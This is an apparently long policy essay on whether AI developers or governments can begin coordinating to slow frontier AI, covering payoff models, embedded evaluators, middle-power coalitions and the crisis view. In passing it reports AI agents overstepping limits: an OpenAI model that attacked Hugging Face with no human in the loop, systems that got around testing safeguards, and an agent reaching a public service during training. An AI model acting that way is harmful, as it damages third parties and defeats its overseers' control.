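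Coordination also becomes harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose that a company benefits from slowing only if every rival slows too, and that each rival independently has a 0.9 chance of doing so. Anthropic's American rivals might be OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. The chance that all five slow is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which is above the 0.5 that the example requires. Adding two Chinese developers, such as Zhipu and Moonshot, lowers the chance to about 0.48. If each rival's chance of slowing is only 0.8, the chance that all slow is below 0.5 even with four rivals, at about 0.41.

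Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic for companies that watch each other closely. If one company's decision to slow makes the others more likely to follow, the chance that all of them slow is higher than these figures. Companies can link their decisions deliberately through conditional commitments.

### Slowing only if others do

A company that makes a conditional commitment agrees to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. A market-leading developer quoted in Lawfare expects it would slow down or temporarily pause on that condition. If such commitments work, a developer risks very little by offering one, because it gets a payoff of 3 when everyone joins and 1 when someone refuses, and avoids the 0 that comes from slowing alone.

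That wording describes what the company expects to do without promising it. In June 2026, Anthropic said a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped (Quartz, 2026). It also warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, such a pause would also need agreed thresholds and a body with the standing to call it, neither of which existed. Anthropic said it would convene policymakers, researchers and other AI companies to discuss the problem.

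Every company may wait for another to go first. To avoid this, a company could take a small step unconditionally and make larger steps depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic has taken a small step with its 14-day wait, but the longer wait that Amodei wants depends on an act of Congress rather than on what OpenAI or Google does. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and thezvi complains that he has not said whether he would want one if all relevant parties joined.

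*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities in tests. In the first, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions. The third adds a single auditor who tests the models of several developers, all of whom pause if any model fails. Only the fourth requires a law, although competition law could obstruct the other three.

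Conditional commitments can also spread bad behaviour. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless company could then lead another to lower standards it would have preferred to keep.

### What evaluators can tell a rival

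If a company cheats and nobody notices for a round, it collects 5 twice before its rival responds. In the repeated example, this raises the weight needed to deter cheating from 0.5 to about 0.71. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. For instance, an evaluator with access to internal systems could probably tell whether researchers had used a new model before its 14-day wait ended.

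A rival developer benefits from an evaluation only if it learns what the evaluator found. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms for METR. METR can publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic has less demanding arrangements with other evaluators. Those on the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish, so OpenAI could infer very little if they published nothing.

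METR has already published an awkward finding about Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that a METR review in November found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. The review was separate from the embedded team's work. Anthropic redacted much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster. Any pacing agreement would face this difficulty, because the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up.

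The single auditor in *Coordinated Pausing* could ease this problem by seeing each company's secrets and telling the others only whether that company had kept its commitments, but every company would have to trust the auditor. METR is the obvious candidate, though a competitor of Anthropic might reasonably want a different one. The New Indian Express notes that Anthropic invites and contracts its own evaluators, and reports a complaint from the investor David Sacks that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

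### Which steps reach China

Most of these steps work better on American rivals than on Chinese ones.

| Step by an American developer | Effect on American rivals | Effect on a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety method | They can adopt it | It can adopt it too |
| Drawing recruits, customers and press to a good practice | Strong, if Amodei is right | Probably weak, since it competes less for the same recruits |
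| Setting a shared scale for jailbreaks | Microsoft and Google are helping to write it | It could use the scale but is not among its authors |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | OpenAI has promised to match this | It could admit its own, but Americans would need a reason to trust them |
| Slowing development | They may follow if they can verify it | It has a chance to catch up |

A Chinese company would not need any government's help to adopt a safety method that Anthropic had published, but a limit on the pace of AI development is much harder to extend to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* asks whether China would slow down too, and describes Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank".

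Amodei's own plan gives companies little to do about China and leaves any agreement with it to governments. A Chinese developer could take the plan's first step, embedded evaluators, because that step is for "each frontier AI company". According to The Indian Express, Amodei says American companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese ones are free to advance. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also relies on governments, recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

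A direct offer from Anthropic would also come from a company that wants to limit China's chip supply. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system designed by advanced economies and presented to everyone else is unlikely to win the cooperation it needs. A private scheme from American companies would probably face the same resistance unless Chinese developers helped design it from the beginning.

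American developers could still help indirectly by working out which limits engineers can follow and which of those outsiders can check, giving governments something practical to negotiate over. But The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years to make room for negotiating limits later. That delay would weaken the supposed advantage of starting with companies, which is that they can act in weeks.

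## The case that neither will start before a crisis

Companies say they need governments, and the two most important governments are reluctant to slow their own companies. Some writers conclude that neither companies nor governments will do much until something goes badly wrong. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in their Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction outweighs the drawbacks of coordination. They think an AI crisis could bring that about, for instance if failing AI systems froze financial markets or people visibly lost control of a system. They don't want a crisis or claim that one would reliably produce good rules.

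### Why the leading states are stuck

The United States can regulate its own companies, so a treaty would add little to what a domestic law could do. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspectors who need access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 needs no inspectors and leaves both sides free to race.

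International institutions are too weak to break this deadlock. The UN works by consensus, so its agreements tend to include only what the least willing members will accept. Most countries are also missing from the existing arrangements. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 states had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

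Governments also have far less money and expertise than the companies they would regulate. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute in 2023, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Regulators mostly depend on what developers choose to disclose. Chesterman sees the same imbalance in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement in which states made commitments about their own laws but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

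This imbalance is a better reason to doubt governments than to doubt companies. A developer has the staff and data to design a workable rule, but competition holds it back. Chesterman complains that writers on AI governance keep saying what "we" should do, although those with power over AI have different kinds of power and no common aim.

### When the leaders want different things

Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to offer terms the others could accept. He thinks many advocates wrongly treat international AI governance as a coordination problem, assuming that some arrangement would satisfy everyone and that the task is to find it.

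The earlier payoff example is based on the assumption he rejects. Both sides got 3 from slowing together and 1 from racing, so both wanted an agreement and feared only cheating. Suppose instead that the United States expects to win the race and values racing at 4. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China slows | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US continues** | 5, 0 | 4, 1 |

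The United States would now turn down a joint slowdown even if inspectors could catch every violation, because it values the slowdown at 3 and the race at 4. If a crisis convinced Washington that the race was worth only 2, it would prefer the joint slowdown, but it would still get 5 by cheating. Only then would there be a coordination problem that inspectors and penalties could help solve.

A trade could have the same effect. In this example, China gains 2 from a joint slowdown and the United States loses 1, so both would be better off if China gave up something worth between 1 and 2 to each side. Leicht himself expects American diplomacy on AI to consist of such deals, though he doubts that the United States wants anything from other countries on AI itself.

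His historical example doesn't involve a sudden disaster either. The victors of the First World War continued a naval arms race for four years after the war. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. If AI development became expensive enough, the leading states might lose interest in racing even without an accident.

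Leicht also thinks governments change their minds about AI too quickly for a treaty negotiated in advance to work. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. Once AI became politically important, senior politicians reopened compromises their officials had reached, and the law almost failed. The same could happen to a treaty if the talks began over jobs and ended over weapons.

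Chesterman states the historical claim more broadly: "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." He points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the agency came twelve years after the bombings, so the crisis alone can't explain why states acted when they did. Chesterman also acknowledges that states acted swiftly on the ozone layer but still struggle to act on climate change, despite fairly clear scientific agreement. Most of his examples are institutions traced back to a crisis, so they leave out crises that led to no institution.

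### Could middle powers start instead?

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think other countries need not wait for Washington and Beijing. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to set common conditions for selling AI in their markets, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of their article. Developers would have to test models before deployment and give independent auditors access. The countries would prepare a joint agenda for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

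Some made-up numbers show why the countries would have to act together. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year in profit, a quarter of it in these markets, and the tests and audits cost $200 million. Refusing would cost the developer $5 billion, so it complies. A country where it earns only $100 million could not impose the same rule alone, because the developer would do better to leave. Once the developer has tested a model for the coalition, it can also sell that model elsewhere, so customers outside the coalition may benefit.

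The EU has already tried something similar, with less success than its size might suggest. Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU standards, has not yet appeared in AI. Many countries that might have copied the EU moved away from hard regulation or sought their own deals with the United States or China. A larger coalition could have the same problem if members defected to get new models sooner.

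Market access is also a weak way to control what a company does before it sells anything. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July was internal, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*, so a rule about products on sale would not have covered it. To cover such models, the coalition would have to make access depend on how a company runs its laboratory. This is a much bigger demand, and a developer might give up $5 billion to avoid losing its lead. A Chinese developer that lets anyone download its model for free would lose even less if it were denied access.

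The United States could also retaliate, and countries that rely on American AI risk losing it. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, notes that the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. A threat to shut out American models would be less credible if the coalition's own hospitals and armies depended on them. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, a week after Washington had halted the release of an Anthropic model. One policy adviser there said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause.

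Chips may give middle powers more leverage. Forethought suggests a deal in which they keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in exchange for continued access to frontier AI. It also considers harsher threats, such as withholding chipmaking equipment or selling it to China. It accepts that many of these demands are far from anything countries would do today, but thinks that could change if governments believed AGI was close. So this leverage, too, may depend on the kind of alarm that, on the crisis view, must come before coordination.

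Middle powers have nevertheless made a proposal. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, told Politico he hopes the United States and China will join, according to *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (InfoCom, 2026).

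Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Britain didn't sign it. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to "explore" working together on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Middle powers can evidently start talks without the two leading states, but they have yet to show that such talks will change what a developer does.

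### How bad a crisis would have to be

Wilkinson and colleagues examine three past crises, and the size of the harm turns out to be a poor guide to what followed.

| Crisis | Harm | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks failed in all major economies, and over $2 trillion in asset value disappeared | A new Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks |
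| WannaCry, a ransomware attack, 2017 | It infected over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | Clearer norms about off-limits targets, but little new governance |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Over 7 million deaths by official counts | A pandemic agreement whose key guidance is missing or non-binding |

They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all major powers, experts in the field already have authority, and states can act through an existing institution. Equal harm prevents any power from blaming another or profiting from its trouble. The financial crisis met all four conditions. The pandemic also hurt every major power, but governments disputed where it came from and whom to believe, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

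The four features make the crisis view easier to test. Without them, its supporters could always say that a crisis that changed nothing was not bad enough. But there are only three cases, and all are crises, so they can't show that governments never coordinate without one.

Public pressure can also grow gradually. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. The president could still veto a law, and overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that is hard at today's level of concern. A crisis that won over those Republicans could be enough for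 an American law, though the law would not bind China.

### Was the Hugging Face breach such a crisis?

People close to the breach disagreed about how much it mattered. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called it a "wake-up call", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns*. The company contained the intrusion, though its incident report recorded more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient to govern AI, as Bolt reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026). Governments were unlikely to treat the breach as an emergency when the victim's own leaders did not agree that it called for new rules.

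Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety company Apollo Research, took it more seriously. *AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*, an article in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports him saying that no human was in the loop, nobody had intended the attack and it did real harm. That makes it important evidence about the technology, but the harm fell mainly on one company, and China could regard it as an American problem. Cybersecurity has respected experts, and Britain's AI Security Institute began studying the incident, but no international body had authority over how OpenAI tests its models. The breach clearly had only one of the four features, the one about expertise.

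The results were correspondingly small. The British government urged organisations to strengthen their cyber defences. By October it was also considering a law to make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). In their call two months after the breach, Norway and Finland mentioned AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems. But according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies. The breach probably helped prompt the call, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the developers' warnings, which came much closer to the launch.

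If so, a limited incident and some public warnings were enough for governments to propose coordination, but not to adopt binding rules. The crisis view is therefore more convincing about binding rules than about who moves first.

A worse incident might not lead to international coordination. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials considering restrictions on open models, limiting access to frontier models and moving control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. He expects more such measures as the dangers grow. Similarly, WannaCry led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks but hardly changed international governance. A government that responds to an AI disaster by taking control of its own developers could race other governments harder.

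### Whether plans made beforehand matter

After a crisis, someone still has to propose what to do. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, which states would draft in calm conditions and adopt quickly when the politics change. States would settle the main obligations in advance but divide the text into parts, so that they could adopt only those that suited the crisis. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough countries supported it. This shows that an early draft can save time. It is also some evidence that a crisis isn't necessary, since Wilkinson and colleagues name none behind the agreement.

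A Forethought paper applies the same reasoning to a joint project to build AGI. It argues that such a project is worth designing now in case some event suddenly changes political sentiment, and it includes a draft treaty in plain English. Under the draft, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide routine matters alone, but releasing a model's weights would take a two-thirds majority and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. The paper says that many of the details are probably wrong, but that a concrete draft is easier to criticise and improve.

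Leicht wants shorter plans. He imagines a crisis summit at two in the morning, where leaders would have no time for an elaborate new institution but might adopt a narrow measure written in the language of labour or security policy. He also worries that detailed proposals designed for today's politics will look out of date when a crisis comes. A draft like Forethought's could still be useful if leaders could take one part, such as its rules on securing model weights, without accepting a joint project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) already reviews many proposals and recommends a conditional safety treaty, so governments would not have to start from nothing.

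Some preparations take much longer than drafting an agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to invest now in technology that would let countries verify an agreement even if they distrust each other. They are unsure whether pacing AI development would do more good than harm, but say their preferred version of it will be impossible without preparation. They also fear that a public backlash could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

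## What AI developers have started since 2023

In May 2023, more than three years before the appeals of autumn 2026, three of OpenAI's founders proposed international oversight of AI. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short note on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian report on the note, they wanted an international body to inspect AI systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. In the short term they wanted the leading companies to coordinate, either through a government-run project or through a collective agreement to limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

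No inspecting body followed, and the founders did not commit OpenAI to any limit of its own. They thought that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway, so they preferred to build it carefully. OpenAI's note, *Governance of superintelligence*, also called for people around the world to decide democratically on limits for AI, but acknowledged that the company did not yet know how to arrange this.

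### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members compare ways of testing models and support a fund for outside safety research. Under an agreement they announced in 2025, they also tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats. The forum shows that competing developers can start working together on their own initiative and continue for years.

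But all six companies are American, with no Chinese developer among them. The founders also didn't act entirely on their own initiative, because days earlier they had been among seven companies that promised the White House they would set up or join such a forum. Membership doesn't limit what a company may train, and sharing a test method doesn't put it far behind its competitors. The Forum is therefore good evidence that American developers will cooperate when they give up little by doing so, but it is no evidence that they would slow down together.

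### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company pledged to pause if the safeguards were not ready, which could have been expensive. Supporters of such policies hoped that once several companies had adopted a safeguard, legislators would find it easier to require it of every company.

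OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by May 2024. That month, governments meeting in Seoul got companies in several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, to promise to write their own. The practice has spread further than anything else American developers have started, although governments had to bring it to China. Checking remained weak. For example, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, last updated in July 2026, is the company's own account of how well it is meeting its promises.

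In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, calls this the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government and says there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent." It grants that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change the policy, but argues that a company should say so if its commitment depends on what others do.

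This is roughly what the payoff example predicts, because slowing alone is the worst outcome for a developer. OpenAI had given itself a similar way out in 2025. Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months, and the company could end it without any other developer's consent. But even the critic's account suggests that the old policy's promises had been good for safety, because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter.

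### Two appeals in the summer of 2026

Four months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic described a verifiable slowdown that other developers would join. Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, wrote the June post. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* summarises their evidence. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Clark and Favaro took this as a warning that AI might soon design and train its own successors.

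Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, found the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, mocked a company for warning of catastrophe and racing ahead anyway. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the post "cost-free" rhetoric about an option Anthropic did not plan to take, and said it was preparation for the company's share offering.

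Marcus was partly right, because the post was not binding and Amodei still rejected a pause in November. But by then Anthropic had delayed one of its own models, which did cost it something.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. It asked the American government to support work on pacing tools so that society would have the option to buy time. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

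Some of the signatories could have made commitments for their companies. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Three years after co-writing OpenAI's note, Sutskever commented that such measures would work only if done internationally, and that doing them badly could make things worse.

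The statement therefore had an international aim, but the companies involved were all from one country. It is also a strange first move, since senior people at the leading developers used it to ask a government to act first.

### The September essay and its replies

By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly asking for the AI race to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeal on 9 September, three days before Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

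Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their risks at that stage to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in a more capable swarm. He thought that slowing down enough to gain even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research.

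His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. The first was the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

Only the second step would have companies coordinate across borders. It might produce little international coordination, because nearly all the frontier developers in democratic countries are American. Amodei also called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging."

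The heads of rival companies replied within hours. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?* Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said AI was worth pursuing only if it helped humanity and stayed under human control. Only Altman's reply included a specific step, the promise to admit evaluators.

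TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model it would delay, or said whether slowing down meant an extra week of tests or six months between generations. The companies already controlled their own release schedules, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both released frontier models earlier that month. Without a definition of slowing down, it is hard to show that a company has broken its promise to do so, and hard for a rival to match that promise.

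OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, but not in response to a rival's offer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and no other company had agreed to pause with it. If OpenAI is right, a developer will sometimes accept such a disadvantage alone, at least after its own systems have gone wrong.

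American officials mostly told the companies to restrain themselves. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes Vice President JD Vance: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said industries could regulate themselves and that rushed rules would make the United States lose the race to China. Other politicians wanted new American laws. House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models.

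Chinese developers may not be free to join such a scheme on their own. In *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says they would follow Beijing's lead. Chan thinks the Chinese government has an interest in safety, since its "worst nightmare" would be a Chinese model attacking critical Chinese systems, but it also sees itself as the underdog in AI. An American company that wants a Chinese rival to slow down may therefore have to persuade Beijing too.

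Developers did take their case to other governments. That September, Altman told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, as ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports. He also warned against leaving the power of advanced AI to a few companies or countries. His appeal included no commitment that a company elsewhere could adopt.

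### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to AP, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and could not be enforced in court.

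Developers asked for oversight first, but the president brought them together and put his name to the resulting accord, which falls well short of law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as an agreement to "self-police", so the government largely left oversight to the companies that had asked for it. The accord has no foreign members and sets no joint limit with China.

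Each company made its promise alongside its rivals and in front of the president, which may have made backing out more embarrassing, but evidently not embarrassing enough to satisfy Amodei.

### What changed on 30 November

Part 2 of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, set out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. The law would also require embedded evaluators and the 60- to 90-day wait.

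According to UA.News, a law could apply the fifth principle, pacing the frontier, by capping the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, or by forbidding them to train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds until their safeguards were good enough. Amodei prefers thresholds, which a government agency would set. A company could then keep advancing if its safety work kept up.

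Anthropic also took steps without waiting for Congress. It postponed pretraining its next model until January, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to InfoCom, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work and plans to move more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, which makes up for some of the lost time.

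This goes further than the September replies because the delay has a start, a minimum length and a stated purpose. But Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Its 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, but he has not promised to do so if a rival adopts the same rule.

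A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models are doing. This is close to Amodei's preferred version of pacing, so OpenAI and Anthropic could probably agree on a rule if they could agree on how to measure capability.

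### Can rivals use the same measure?

OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives a one-in-ten chance to the piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is 10. If it gives a one-in-five chance, its perplexity is 5. Lower is better. More generally, for *N* pieces of text to which a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with *n* = *N*,

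perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. One possible reason is that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models each give a word a 1% chance. If one company treats the word as a single piece, its perplexity per piece is 100, but if the other splits it into two pieces and its model gives each a 10% chance, the figure is 10, although the prediction is equally good. The companies could solve this by agreeing to use the same text and count it the same way.

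A harder problem is that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki also admits. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at difficult tasks. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, presumably for this reason.

OpenAI has published commercially sensitive figures on how its models' perplexity has changed over time, to help establish a shared measure. A foreign developer could do the same without signing an agreement. However, according to InfoCom, the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

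Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In the assurance game, where each developer would slow down if it trusted the others to do so, this lack of knowledge alone could keep everyone racing. It also reflects poorly on the Frontier Model Forum, because OpenAI still does not know enough about what its American rivals are doing after more than three years of membership.

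The proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have. In 2023 Altman and Brockman asked for an international inspection body. By November 2026 they were more specific about what to measure but no longer named an institution to do it.

### Are developers asking for rules that suit them?

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that the fixed costs of compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. To use made-up numbers, if evaluators, audits and reports cost $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a start-up with $60 million would spend half. Sacks added that the plan would not work for the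 many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

VandeHei and Allen report that AI safety advocates have long held that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. This answers only part of the objection, because the developer of a dangerous small model may still be unable to afford the audits.

Amodei proposed rules for frontier AI, which is a better answer to Sacks. A business that adapts a small model for its accounts department should fall below any sensible threshold. The cost to small developers therefore depends on where a regulator sets the threshold, and Amodei has left that to an agency. He also wants powers that a regulator could use to stop Anthropic's own training runs, which seems a lot to risk if he only wants to hold back start-ups.

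Some evidence supports Sacks. In October critics got hold of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of the company's leading lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that following it should not protect companies from liability for harm. thezvi agrees on both points.

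The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. The October leak fits both accounts, because Anthropic had been promoting a draft that critics thought favoured the company too much, and publicity made it promise changes.

The charge, fair or not, makes it harder for developers to start international coordination. Vance compared the companies' requests to a "trojan horse". *National Review*'s editors are suspicious of "early movers who call for government regulation", The Week reports. Chinese officials have at least as much reason as these American conservatives to distrust a proposal because an American company made it.

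### Which of the five jobs developers have done

| Job | Among American developers | Across borders |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Several proposals, but no Chinese developer has publicly joined one directly |
| Convening | The Frontier Model Forum has met since 2023 | Governments brought companies together at Seoul |
| Binding | Companies have made promises they can withdraw | None |
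| Verifying | METR has limited access inside Anthropic | None |
| Enforcing | None | None |

Competition has not stopped AI developers from proposing inspections, shared standards, slowdowns and capability limits, and one company has followed another's lead on evaluators. But no developer or government in another country has yet joined them in an arrangement to limit the pace of AI. The Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to starting international coordination of another kind, and in that case governments brought the participants together.

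Verification has begun, but only on terms the companies set. thezvi cannot see how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta could not easily game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. METR's access makes such practices easier to notice at Anthropic, but METR cannot force Anthropic to change them.

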